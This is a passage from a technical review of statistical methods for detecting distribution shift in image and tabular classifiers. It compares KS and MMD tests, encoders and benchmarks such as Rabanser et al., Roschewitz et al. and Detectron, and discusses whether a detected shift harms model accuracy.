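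Using an encoder did not always improve detection over raw pixels. With 10,000 images, separate KS tests on all 784 or 3,072 pixel values detected more shifts than the same tests on features from PCA, the random projection or the trained autoencoder, despite a far harsher Bonferroni correction. Those encoders lost more detection power by discarding information than they gained from needing fewer tests. With 10 images, the tests on raw pixels detected 3% of shifts, compared with 11% to 19% for the encoders. The kernel test on raw pixels was the weakest kernel combination at 100 images, but at 1,000 it did as well as the one on PCA features.

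Each average comes from about 300 runs (ten shift types, two datasets, three affected fractions and five splits). The runs reuse the same images, so they are not independent. If they were, the 4-point difference at 100 images would be about one standard error, and the 9-point difference at 1,000 images would be a little over two. The tables are also slightly inconsistent. The main table lists 43% for the best kernel combination at 100 images, while the breakdowns by shift type and by affected fraction imply 39% and 40%.

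### The same encoder under both tests

Comparing the best result from each route mixes the effect of the encoder with the effect of the test, so it is better to compare the tests within each row of the table, where the encoder is the same. At 1,000 images, the per-feature KS tests and the kernel test are within a point of each other for raw pixels, PCA and the random projection. The kernel test is 4 to 5 points ahead for the two autoencoders, and the KS tests win only for softmax outputs, by 20 points. Averaged over the six rows, the KS tests detect 57% of shifts and the kernel tests 56%.

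The benchmark shows that KS tests suit softmax outputs unusually well, not that per-feature tests are better in general. The likely reason is the shape of those outputs. A confident classifier gives most images a vector with one entry close to 1 and the rest close to 0. If blurring lowers the top probability from 0.999 to 0.98, the vector moves very little compared with the distance between two classes, so a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth set by typical distances barely changes in value. The KS test uses only the order of the values, so a fall from 0.999 to 0.98 can count as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it involves the same weakness of the median rule that appeared earlier with clustered data.

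In 2018 they reported that per-feature tests outperformed kernel tests, but in 2019 they reported that the two were comparable. Between the two reports, the kernel tests' detection rates at 1,000 images rose from 18% to 55% for raw pixels, from 28% to 55% for PCA, and from 19% to 54% for the random projection. No per-feature rate at that sample size changed by more than 9 percentage points. Changes as large as those in the kernel rates suggest that implementation details, perhaps the bandwidth, matter at least as much as the choice between the two kinds of test.

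### Rates by type of shift

The next table breaks down the best combination of each route, again in percentages.

| Shift | Softmax and KS, 100 images | Softmax and KS, 1,000 | Softmax and KS, 10,000 | Untrained autoencoder and MMD, 100 images | Untrained autoencoder and MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 3 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Medium noise | 13 | 23 | 37 | 3 | 30 |
| Large noise | 63 | 87 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
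| Small image change | 30 | 70 | 93 | 30 | 63 |
| Medium image change | 67 | 90 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Large image change | 70 | 97 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| Adversarial images | 43 | 83 | 90 | 27 | 40 |
| Class removal | 7 | 40 | 70 | 13 | 30 |
| Medium image change and class removal | 93 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 87 |
| Class 0 only, with medium image change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nearly all the entries are multiples of one thirtieth, which fits 30 runs per entry (two datasets, three fractions and five splits). For medium noise, 23% and 30% are therefore 7 and 9 runs, a difference too small to be meaningful. The 10% for small noise is 3 runs. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would give three or more false alarms in 30 runs about one time in five, so there is no clear evidence that the softmax route ever detected small noise, even with 10,000 images.

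Large noise is the only shift that the kernel combination detects more often than the softmax route at both sample sizes. With 10 images, it detected half of these shifts, while the softmax route detected 17%. Training may make a classifier less sensitive to noise, which doesn't help it identify objects, whereas an untrained network hasn't been through that process. At 1,000 images, the softmax route has its largest lead on adversarial images (83% against 40%), but this comparison favours it because the attack works by changing a classifier's outputs.

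Class removal is among the types of shift that BBSD detects least often, even though it is the only pure label shift and so the only type covered by BBSD's theorem. The theorem guarantees that the outputs will change, but the change can be small.

### What the averages combine

The 40% for class removal is a poor estimate of the chance of detecting any particular removal, because it averages three very unequal changes. Each dataset has ten classes of roughly equal size. Removing all of class 0 takes its share from 10% to 0, removing half takes it to 5.3%, and removing a tenth takes it to 9.1%. For an accurate classifier, the gap in the KS test on the class 0 output is about equal to the fall in this share. With ten tests at level 0.005 and samples of equal size, the KS threshold reaches the three gaps at these sample sizes:

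| Share of class 0 removed | KS gap | Images needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.100 | about 600 |
| 50% | 0.047 | about 2,700 |
| 10% | 0.009 | about 73,000 |

With 1,000 images, the test should detect nearly every complete removal and few of the others, for an average somewhat above 33%. With 10,000, it should detect the complete and half removals, for an average of about 67%. The observed averages, 40% and 70%, agree well with the formula. An operator would learn more from the formula than from the benchmark, because the formula gives the sample size needed to detect the removal that matters.

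The affected fraction has a similar effect on the other shifts. With 1,000 images, the softmax route detects 54% of shifts at δ = 10%, 72% at 50% and 84% at 100%, while the kernel combination detects 44%, 60% and 78%. The 54% overstates how well the softmax route detects shifts that affect only 10% of images, because the last two types of shift in the table are large at any δ. One always transforms half of the images, and the other always removes nine classes out of ten. The softmax route detects both in every run at this sample size, but it averages only about 43% on the other eight types. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when only 10% of the images in a sample are affected.

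The overall ranking also depends on the mix of shift types. At 1,000 images, the kernel combination would have led by 46% to 40% if the benchmark had contained only the three levels of noise, and the softmax route would have led by 86% to 73% if it had contained only the three image changes. The ten equally weighted types weren't based on a survey of real deployments, so "70% of shifts" describes this list and not the shifts that a monitor will encounter. One reviewer also found it odd that Rabanser and colleagues averaged MNIST with CIFAR-10, and they replied that they wanted to know whether any single method was consistently best. An average alone can't show this, because a method can have the best average and still lose badly on some types, as the softmax route does on large noise with 10 images.

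### False alarm rates

Power comparisons are fair only between tests with the same actual false alarm rate. All the tests had a nominal rate of 5%, but the Bonferroni correction and the coarse p-values of small samples can push the actual rate of the KS tests well below that. With 10 images, and again with 20, the softmax route raised no alarm in any of the 120 runs with small noise, medium noise, small image changes or class removal. A test with an actual rate of 5% should have raised about six alarms in 120 runs even if those shifts had no effect. The kernel combination raised about ten with 10 images. The runs overlap, so these counts are imprecise, but they suggest that the softmax route had a lower actual false alarm rate than the kernel combination. Calibrating both to the same rate would probably widen the softmax route's lead in small samples.

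Neither the paper nor its appendix has a table of false alarms on unshifted data, which would be a direct check. The appendix plots p-values for randomly shuffled versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a combination of MNIST with USPS (also handwritten digits). The main text adds COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. Rabanser and colleagues report that their tests correctly detected no shift when they shuffled the COIL-100 views at random, but detected one when the reference images showed the objects from 0 to 175 degrees and the target images from 180 to 355.

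The plots don't give enough information to determine the false alarm rates. Each curve in the main text is a mean p-value over five runs, and a mean well above 0.05 is weak evidence of how often single runs fall below it. Five runs are also far too few to estimate a rate. If none raised an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Pooling all six datasets would give 30 runs, and even if none raised an alarm, that would only rule out rates above about 10%.

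The tests detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers generally treat as draws from the same distribution. The images that the domain classifier ranked as most unusual included many sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and better centred. A pixel-by-pixel KS comparison of the two groups of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Rabanser and colleagues chose the sixes after looking at the data, but the p-value remains far below the threshold even when multiplied by ten to allow for the choice of digit. The detected shift is therefore real, although it does not visibly harm a classifier's performance. The simulated shifts avoid this problem because they start from random splits.

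### Comparisons the benchmark leaves out

The NeurIPS reviewers' main objection was that every method in the comparison was a two-sample test. The meta-review, which summarises their discussion, included a request that Rabanser and colleagues add other kinds of methods if they could, but acceptance did not depend on it. The published tables still contain only two-sample tests, so readers can use them to find the best encoder for a given test, but not to judge whether a simpler monitor, such as one that tracks the classifier's average confidence, would have done as well.

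Another reviewer asked whether the choice of kernel affected the results. Rabanser and colleagues promised to try other bandwidths, but the published appendix has no such comparison. The MMD results therefore cover only one rule for choosing the bandwidth. Later methods such as MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE combine many bandwidths and might have done better, especially on softmax outputs.

Adversarial images are one of the ten types of shift in the study, although the same reviewer mistakenly thought it covered only natural shifts. These images are designed to make the classifier err, not to evade the monitor, so the benchmark doesn't include attacks designed to keep the encoded distribution unchanged.

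The most favourable reviewer regretted that the study used only images and treated them as independent, not as a stream over time. The published conclusion leaves both limitations to future work. Each rate in the tables therefore refers to one test on one batch of independent images.

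## Detection rates with other encoders, shifts and data

In the 2019 benchmark, KS tests on softmax outputs detected more shifts than any other combination of encoder and test when samples had 100 or more images. Later studies use larger images, other networks and real changes of scanner or hospital. Tests on softmax outputs still do well when a shift changes what the classifier predicts, but they can miss other shifts completely.

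### A partial reproduction

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reran three of the 2019 combinations: KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on sparse random projections, and a kernel test. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. The largest differences, about 14 points, were for the random projections. At 1,000 images, the kernel test's detection rate was within one point of the 2019 figure, which supports the 2019 kernel results over the much lower ones of 2018. They left out softmax outputs and autoencoders, so they didn't check the combinations that did best.

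It reports results separately for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which the original averages combine. When an image change and a class removal occurred together, all three methods detected every shift on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. The kernel test detected 60% of class removals on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10.

### Prevalence, sex and scanner in medical images

Roschewitz and colleagues ran their tests on four collections of medical images. Two contain chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia (RSNA Pneumonia and PadChest), one contains mammograms labelled for breast density (EMBED), and one pools retinal photographs from India, France and the United States, labelled for diabetic retinopathy. They created each shift by choosing which unaltered images went into the target sample, changing its disease prevalence, its share of female patients, or its mix of scanners or sources.

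They compared BBSD, which runs a KS test on each softmax output, with an MMD test on 32 principal components of an encoder's embeddings, both at α = 0.05. The reference sample had 2,000 X-rays, 1,000 retinal photographs or 1,000 mammogram exams of four images each. Target samples ranged from 100 to 1,000 images, and each detection rate comes from 200 random samples.

BBSD was clearly better at finding changes in prevalence. With 1,000 images, the MMD detectors found fewer than half of these shifts on average. The MMD detectors were better at finding the other shifts. BBSD detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of female patients on chest X-rays, which is no better than a test that ignored the images. With 250 mammogram exams, BBSD detected 25% of scanner changes, while the MMD test detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights.

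These results compare outputs with embeddings. They don't show whether KS or MMD is the better test, because Roschewitz and colleagues didn't apply KS tests to embeddings or MMD to softmax outputs.

The main comparison used five ResNet-50 encoders. One had random weights, one had learned to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, and one was the medical classifier's own. The other two were self-supervised, one on ImageNet and one on medical images of the same type as the test data. With 250 images, the self-supervised encoders detected an average of 85% of changes in the share of female patients, and with 1,000 they detected 100%. The two supervised encoders did worse. On the RSNA X-rays, neither detected a fall in the share of female patients from 44% to 25%, even in large samples.

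That fall would be easy to detect with a feature that identified sex perfectly, because the feature's KS gap would be 0.19 and the threshold for 100 target images against 2,000 reference images is 0.14. Either the supervised embeddings contained little information about sex, or other variation in the 32 components obscured it.

The two trained ImageNet encoders had the same architecture and were trained on the same kind of photographs, so the training objective probably explains the difference between them. The self-supervised one outperformed the encoder trained on medical images in some tests on PadChest and EMBED, mostly for subtle shifts and small samples. A hospital might therefore be able to download a suitable encoder instead of training one. On the retinal photographs, the self-supervised encoders didn't differ significantly from one another. They included RetFound, a transformer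 trained on a large collection of retinal images.

False alarm rates were close to 5%, except for BBSD's on the mammograms, which was somewhat higher. The excess may arise because the ordinary KS test assumes that images are independent, whereas the four images in each exam come from one patient and resemble one another. The MMD test permuted whole exams, which preserves its false alarm rate. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the excess to chance differences between small samples when some classes are rare, but this seems less likely because the KS threshold already allows for chance differences.

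An earlier study of retinal images by Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) ranked the methods differently. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, it found that domain classifiers and BBSD detected real shifts in data for diabetic retinopathy models, with a sensitivity that depended on the number of images, and that MMD tests were less accurate. MMD's success with self-supervised encoders suggests that such a ranking may not hold for a new encoder. Roschewitz and colleagues left out domain classifiers and deep kernels because both need new training for every target sample, which requires a lot of computation for continuous monitoring.

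### Naming the type of shift

Tests on softmax outputs and tests on embeddings detect different shifts, so Roschewitz and colleagues combine them. Their joint detector takes one p-value from each softmax output and one from an MMD test on self-supervised embeddings, then applies a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 images, its detection rate was above 80% for nearly every shift. In two-class tasks, one of the two softmax outputs is redundant, and dropping it could make the detector slightly more sensitive because the correction would divide α by two instead of three.

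If the joint detector raises an alarm, a second procedure tries to name the shift:

1. Estimate the prevalence in the target sample from the classifier's outputs.
2. Resample the reference images to match that prevalence.
3. Repeat the MMD test on the embeddings. If the difference is no longer significant, report a prevalence shift.
4. If the difference remains, repeat BBSD. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, report both prevalence and covariate shift. Otherwise report covariate shift alone.

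The table shows how often the procedure named the shift correctly. For mammograms, 250 exams count as 1,000 images.

| Actual shift | Data | Target images | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | All four collections | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | All four collections | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or source | X-rays and retinal photographs (500 images), mammograms (250 exams) | 500 or 1,000 | 89% |
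| Sex and prevalence | RSNA | 1,000 | 97% |
| Sex and prevalence | PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
| Source and prevalence | Retinal photographs | 1,000 | 100% |
| Scanner and prevalence | PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |
| Scanner and prevalence | EMBED | 1,000 | 79% |

One weakness is that step 3 treats a non-significant result as evidence of no covariate shift. If a hospital has both an outbreak and a slight scanner change, and the MMD test is too weak to detect the scanner change, the procedure reports only the outbreak.

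A new scanner can also be mistaken for an outbreak. In the earlier example, a new X-ray machine raised the estimated prevalence from 10% to 30% although the true prevalence stayed the same. If the reference images were resampled to 30% prevalence, the flagged shares would agree, but the embeddings would still differ because of the machine. The procedure would then correctly report a change in the images but wrongly report a change in prevalence as well. The full probabilities might still differ and prevent this error. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that changes in image characteristics and in prevalence can affect the outputs in similar ways.

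### KS and MMD on the same ImageNet features

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, ran each test on each representation. They used three ImageNet classifiers: ResNet50, the smaller MobileNetV3-S, and ViT-T, a small vision transformer. They randomly split 50,000 validation photographs 15 times, each time using 49,000 as the reference sample and the other 1,000 to build windows of 10 to 1,000 images. The shifts were adversarial changes, noise, rotation, zooming out, and two collections of unusual photographs, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A.

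The study treats an unshifted window as the positive case, so its false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate is the share of shifted windows that a detector misses when its false alarm rate is 5%. The table below converts these figures to detection rates and averages them over the three networks. The 5% point is imprecise because there are only 15 splits.

| Features and test | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
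|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS | 37% | 68% | 76% | 97% |
| Softmax outputs, MMD | 25% | 56% | 58% | 75% |
| Embeddings, KS | 31% | 58% | 55% | 67% |
| Embeddings, MMD | 23% | 59% | 59% | 66% |
| Highest softmax probability, t-test | 32% | 53% | 64% | 86% |
| Coverage-based detector | 27% | 81% | 81% | 97% |

The 2019 pattern also appears on much larger images. KS beats MMD by a wide margin on softmax outputs, while on embeddings the two are within 6 points of each other for windows of 50 or more, and neither is consistently ahead. The comparison at a window of 1,000 images is somewhat unfair to MMD, because Bar-Shalom and colleagues limited its reference sample to 1,000 images to save computation. In a comparison of means, MMD therefore had the equivalent of two samples of 1,000 images, while the KS tests had the equivalent of two samples of nearly 2,000. At a window of 100,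 the equivalent sample sizes are 182 for MMD and 200 for KS, so the limit explains little of the 18-point gap there.

The t-test on the highest softmax probability tracks only the classifier's average confidence. The 2019 benchmark did not include this simple kind of monitor. Averaged over the three networks, the t-test detected more shifts than either test on embeddings at windows of 100 and 1,000, though Bar-Shalom and colleagues consider it ineffective. On ResNet50, it was much worse than KS tests on all the outputs.

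Results for single shifts on ResNet50 show why no representation is best for every shift. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside the ImageNet distribution, windows of 20 images gave an AUROC of 0.97 with KS on embeddings, 0.95 with MMD on embeddings and 0.70 with KS on softmax outputs. The confidence monitor had an AUROC of only 0.42 even with 1,000 images. For a slight zoom out, KS on softmax outputs reached 1.00 with 500 images, while KS on embeddings was no better than guessing, with 0.27 at 500 images and 0.41 at 1,000. With 15 windows of each kind, chance alone gives an AUROC a standard error of about 0.11, so small differences between methods on a single shift mean little.

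The softmax outputs are a function of the embeddings, so the embeddings must contain some evidence of the zoom. The tests do not detect it, presumably because each of the 2,048 features contains only a little of it.

### A detector that uses only confidence

The coverage-based detector in the last row of the table is Bar-Shalom and colleagues' own method. It measures confidence as 1 minus the entropy of the softmax outputs. For any threshold θ, the coverage is the share of images whose confidence is at least θ. The detector works as follows:

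1. Choose ten target coverages between 10% and 100%, and find a confidence threshold for each from the reference sample.
2. For each threshold, compute a lower bound on the true coverage that holds with a probability of at least 99%.
3. In each window, measure the coverage at the ten thresholds and average the amounts by which it falls below the bounds, counting zero where it doesn't.
4. Raise an alarm if a t-test finds that this average is significantly above zero.

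Coverage at θ is the share of inputs with confidence at or above θ. The method is therefore close to a one-sided Cramér–von Mises test on a single feature, confidence, evaluated at ten points. It needs no correction for testing many features, which may explain why it leads at windows of 50 and 100. However, it can't detect a shift that leaves the distribution of confidence unchanged or makes the classifier more confident.

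For windows of 10, Bar-Shalom and colleagues emphasise the result on ViT-T, where their detector had an AUROC of 0.89 and no other method exceeded 0.69. At a false alarm rate of 5%, however, it found 44% of shifts on that network, only slightly more than the 41% for KS on softmax outputs. Averaged over the three networks, it found fewer shifts than KS. The two measures can differ because AUROC averages over all false alarm rates, including those too high to be acceptable in practice.

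The t-test's p-value is also unreliable. The bounds account for sampling error in the reference sample but not in the window. With no shift, the coverage of 100 images falls below a typical bound nearly half the time. The t-test also treats ten readings from the same image as independent. By a rough calculation, a test at a nominal 5% level would give false alarms on about 15% to 25% of windows. This doesn't affect the detection rates in the table, which depend on the ranking of windows, not on the p-values. An operator could avoid the problem by setting the threshold from unshifted windows.

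The method is also fast. With a simulated reference sample of a million images, one decision took 0.0005 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for KS on softmax outputs. Much of that difference arises because the KS test processes the entire reference sample again for every window. It would be far faster if the reference values for each softmax output were sorted once and each window's values were looked up in the sorted lists.

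### Distances from the average image of each class

In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) look for features that preserve more information than softmax outputs without being too numerous. They start from a layer of the classifier that multiplies its inputs a₁, a₂, … by a weight matrix W. For each image x, the activation graph G(x) is the matrix of products Wⱼᵢaᵢ(x). They average these matrices over the training images of each class c to get Ḡ_c. The image's feature for class c is the distance from G(x) to Ḡ_c.

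The construction is simpler than it sounds. Because W is the same for every image,

‖G(x) − Ḡ_c‖² = Σᵢ (aᵢ(x) − āᵢ,c)² Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ²,

where āᵢ,c is the average of aᵢ over class c. Each feature is therefore a weighted distance between the image's embedding and the average embedding of one class. Ten classes give ten features, the same number as the softmax outputs. Arnal and colleagues ran KS tests with a Bonferroni correction on both, so the comparison isolates the effect of the encoder.

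The table gives detection rates on MNIST with 100 images, half of them altered, at three of the six strengths tested. Each rate comes from 1,500 random draws.

| Shift and features | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, MAGDiff | 29.3% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Noise, softmax | 0.1% | 17.6% | 98.9% |
| Blur, MAGDiff | 4.3% | 63.1% | 92.4% |
| Blur, softmax | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% |
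| Rotation, translation, zoom and shear, MAGDiff | 32.7% | 78.5% | 98.9% |
| Rotation, translation, zoom and shear, softmax | 0.1% | 11.5% | 86.3% |

Both methods kept their false alarm rates below 5%, but the softmax test's rate may have been lower than MAGDiff's. The softmax test raised an alarm in at most 0.1% of trials at strength 2, so its false alarm rate must have been far below 5%. Part of MAGDiff's advantage at low strengths could therefore come from a less conservative threshold. Calibration can't plausibly explain the gap under strong blur, where MAGDiff detects the shift in 92% of trials and the softmax test in 5%.

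Averaged over all datasets and settings, MAGDiff detected 41% of shifts with 100 images and 80% with 1,000, compared with 25% and 59% for softmax outputs. On Fashion MNIST, however, MAGDiff detected 44.9% on average using features from the last layer, compared with 46.2% for softmax outputs. Taking features from two layers earlier raised MAGDiff's rate to 53.7%, which is consistent with the idea that a classifier loses evidence of a shift layer by layer.

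MAGDiff did not improve detection of label shift. Arnal and colleagues had expected this, because the softmax outputs already summarise the network's information about the label. They also tested both sets of features together and found the results unimpressive, which they attribute to the Bonferroni correction. The correction seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since going from 10 to 20 features raises the KS threshold by only about 6%.

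### Small windows of aerial photographs

Almansour and Tonguz tested the embeddings of ResNet18, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer, on real differences between collections of aerial photographs. They trained each network on one collection, RESISC45, and took target images from two others.

With ResNet18 embeddings and one of the target collections, the Cramér–von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate, even in the smallest windows (16 images). A detector based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, had a low detection rate in small windows and a higher one in larger windows. The same detector could behave differently with another network or target collection.

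Detecting a shift in windows this small is difficult when each feature is tested separately. ResNet18 has 512 features, so with 16 images and a large reference sample, the Bonferroni threshold for the KS gap is about 0.56, and at least one feature has to change drastically to exceed it. With 64 images, the threshold is about 0.28.

The study's main text reports alarms only on shifted windows and gives no false alarm rate. The high detection rate at 16 images could therefore mean that the test is sensitive, or that it raises too many alarms whether or not the data has shifted. The main text also doesn't specify whether the reference embeddings came from photographs used to train the network. If they did, new photographs would look shifted even without a real shift.

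### Tables without a learned encoder

With tabular data, a monitor can test the columns directly. After reproducing the 2019 figures, Pullu and colleagues tested 11 columns of a table with 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They gave each row an artificial label. After a certain point, they changed the rule that generated some of the labels and left the other columns unchanged. Because the tests included the label, they could detect a change that a monitor of unlabelled inputs would miss.

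Pullu and colleagues divided the rows into 50 consecutive blocks and compared each block with a fixed reference sample. Their preferred method was an MMD test with random Fourier features. When the change flipped 5% to 10% of the labels overall, the test detected 80.4% of the affected blocks and gave false alarms on 3.2% of the others. It detected none of the affected blocks when the change flipped less than 0.6% of the labels. The average detection rate across all eight scenarios was 40.2%.

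The 3.2% false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks because it comes from one false alarm in each of four scenarios that use the same underlying rows. The four alarms are probably one event counted four times, a block whose statistic was about 20 times the average for unshifted blocks. Pullu and colleagues attribute this high value to natural variation in traffic. They also set the threshold using 29 unshifted blocks from one of these scenarios, so the evaluation isn't fully independent of the calibration.

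The KS test on individual columns raised an alarm on every block, shifted or not. Two columns contained identifiers, one with about 5.9 million distinct values. The reference sample and the blocks came from different parts of the table, which produced a KS gap of about 0.20 in the identifier columns, compared with a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.02 for the sample sizes used. The real change in the label produced a gap of about 0.06, so a KS test without the identifiers might have detected it. Pullu and colleagues did not test whether matched sampling or removing the identifiers would solve the problem.

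The exact MMD test also raised an alarm on 98.4% of unshifted blocks. The contrast between 3.2% and 100% therefore depends heavily on how the thresholds were set, since only the preferred method's threshold was calibrated on normal blocks. A new threshold alone wouldn't have fixed the KS test, because its largest gap came from the identifiers and didn't vary with the size of the real shift.

A second experiment used public simulated data streams in which the distribution of the inputs stays constant while their relation to the label changes. Kernel tests and tests on projections detected the change in all five families of streams. KS tests on individual columns missed it completely in two, for the same reason that they fail in the earlier example, where only the correlation between two features changes.

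Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt reached a similar conclusion to Roschewitz and colleagues on 21 tabular datasets, with samples of 10 to 2,000 rows. The most accurate detector overall combined BBSD with KS tests on the original columns, using a threshold set separately for each dataset. A domain classifier also did well on its own, although it had done worse than the best methods on the small images of the 2019 benchmark.

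For their accuracy figures, they averaged the p-values from five runs and counted a detection if the average was below the significance level, so the figures are not ordinary detection rates. The rule penalises inconsistent detectors, because a single run with p = 0.3 makes the average at least 0.06, a miss at the 5% level even if the other four p-values are near zero. It also makes false alarms very rare, since without a shift, five independent p-values would average below 0.05 only about once in 120,000 cases.

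The closest comparison for text is Leong's MMD test on safety-classifier embeddings, which detected every shifted stream. But those shifts were large, and the study didn't run KS and MMD on the same text features, so it can't show whether the pattern from images extends to language.

### What changes with the encoder

KS outperformed MMD on softmax outputs in both studies that ran the two tests on the same outputs. The images ranged from 28 pixels wide to full ImageNet photographs. Both studies chose the MMD bandwidth with the median rule or a close variant, so the result may not apply to newer kernel tests that combine many bandwidths. On embeddings, neither test consistently outperforms the other.

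Whether softmax outputs or embeddings detect shift better depends on the classifier and the shift. Softmax outputs did much better in the ImageNet study than in the medical one, perhaps partly because of the number of classes. An ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 probabilities, which can reflect many changes in an image, while a pneumonia classifier with two classes produces only one independent number. Most of the ImageNet shifts also made classification harder, whereas a change in the share of female patients need not affect the prediction.

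The medical results are more relevant to a hospital with a two-class classifier. They support monitoring the classifier's outputs for changes in prevalence and self-supervised embeddings for changes in patients or scanners. Running one KS test on the outputs and one MMD test on the embeddings, each at α/2, raises the KS threshold by only about 9%.

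## Whether a detected shift harms the model

An alarm is evidence that the encoded distributions differ. If they do, the input distributions differ too, because a fixed encoder can't create a shift. The alarm doesn't establish whether the model's accuracy has fallen.

Suppose the label probabilities given an input stay the same, and let a(x) be the probability that the model is right on input x. The change in accuracy is then

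∫ (q(x) − p(x)) a(x) dx.

A shift harms the model if the inputs that become more common are ones the model tends to get wrong. For example, a pneumonia classifier might be right on 98% of sharp X-rays and 70% of blurred ones. If the share of blurred images rises from 20% to 30%, accuracy falls from 92.4% to 89.6%. If the share instead drops to 10%, accuracy rises to 95.2%. A two-sample test detects either shift about as easily.

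If the label probabilities stay fixed, accuracy can't change by more than the total variation distance between p and q, so a tiny shift can do only a little harm. But a small Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) gap in every feature doesn't prove that the shift is tiny, because the encoder may hide most of it.

### Why a small p-value doesn't measure harm

A consistent test detects ever smaller differences as the samples grow. For one feature at α = 0.05, the KS threshold is 0.10 with about 370 inputs in each sample, 0.01 with about 37,000 and 0.001 with 3.7 million. Two periods of real traffic never have exactly the same distribution, so a busy service that uses large windows could get an alarm for every window. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that engineers use drift metrics as a proxy for lost performance, although the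 two correlate only weakly.

With small samples, the test can miss a harmful shift. If each sample has 20 inputs, the threshold is 0.43, so the test will usually fail to detect a fault that ruins 30% of the images. The resulting large p-value would not measure how many diagnoses were wrong.

An operator can avoid alarms about trivial differences by also requiring the gap to exceed a minimum size. This helps with large windows, but a large shift can still be harmless.

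### Two shifts without apparent harm

Rabanser and colleagues detected a change of viewing angle in the COIL-100 turntable photographs but found that it did not lower the classifier's accuracy. They concluded that the classifier was safe to use on the new views.

The stated sample sizes leave some doubt about this result. The reference angles run from 0 to 175 degrees in steps of 5, which gives 3,600 images of the 100 objects, but the paper lists 4,800 images for training and validation together. If the training images included some views from the other side, that could partly explain why accuracy held.

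In the other example, the sixes in the original MNIST test set lean a little differently from those in the training set but are still easy to recognise. The paper's check for harm classed this shift as harmless despite its tiny p-value.

### Labelling the most unusual inputs

To check whether a detected shift harms the model, an expert labels the inputs that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target sample, and the operator measures the deployed model's accuracy on them. If that accuracy is well below the model's accuracy on reference data, the operator treats the shift as harmful.

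Rabanser and colleagues report that this separated harmful from harmless shifts in their experiments. They needed roughly 10 to 100 labels per 10,000 images to approximate the accuracy on the target data. They acknowledge that access to correct labels is a strong assumption.

The labelled inputs aren't a random sample, so the model's accuracy on them can be far from its overall accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 target X-rays come from a broken detector. The model is right on half of those and on 95% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 92.75%. A good domain classifier would rank the 50 faulty images first, and the model's accuracy on the top 20 would be about 50%. The operator would learn that a serious problem exists but could badly overestimate its extent.

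Unusual images may be harder to classify even without a shift, so average reference accuracy is too demanding a baseline. A fairer baseline would be accuracy on reference images with similarly high domain-classifier scores. The heuristic can also miss harm entirely if the model's new errors are on images that the domain classifier does not score highly.

In this example, a random sample of 100 target images would give an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy, with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. But only about five of those images would come from the broken detector, so an operator with enough labels has reason to use both samples.

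### When only the label probabilities change

The model can also get worse without any change in its inputs. The earlier classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, at a prevalence of 10%. If physicians adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia that excludes half of these cases, and the classifier flags the excluded patients as often as the remaining cases, its accuracy falls from 89% to 86%, and the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia falls from 47% to 24%.

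No test on the images or their encodings can detect this change. Labels or outside information, such as a notice that the definition has changed, would reveal it.

### Detectron: training classifiers to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, which looks for harm without target labels. It tries to train a new classifier that is as good as the deployed one on the original distribution but disagrees with it on the target inputs. This should be difficult if the training data largely determine the predictions for those inputs, so if it is easy, the training data give little reason to trust the deployed model there.

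The procedure for n target inputs is as follows:

1. Train a new classifier g on the labelled training data with the ordinary loss, and on the target inputs with a loss that rewards disagreement with the deployed classifier f.
2. Set aside the target inputs on which g disagrees with f, and train another classifier to disagree on the remainder. Use at most five classifiers.
3. Record the disagreement rate, which is the share of target inputs on which at least one new classifier disagrees with f.
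4. Raise an alarm if this rate exceeds the 95th percentile of the rates from 100 earlier runs on n unseen inputs from the original distribution.

For N classes, the disagreement loss on a target input x is

−(1/(N − 1)) Σ log g_c(x),

where g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to class c, and the sum covers every class except f's prediction. The loss is smallest when g divides its probability equally among those other classes. Its weight is 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing on all n target inputs counts for less than getting one more training input right.

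Detectron trains and measures on the same target inputs, which would normally invalidate a test. Its threshold accounts for the resulting overfitting because each calibration run repeats the training on new inputs from the original distribution. The method requires up to 500 training runs before deployment and up to five for each window, although each run starts from the deployed model and can be short.

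For each input, a second version averages the class probabilities from f and the new classifiers. It then uses a KS test to compare the entropy of these averages between target and original inputs.

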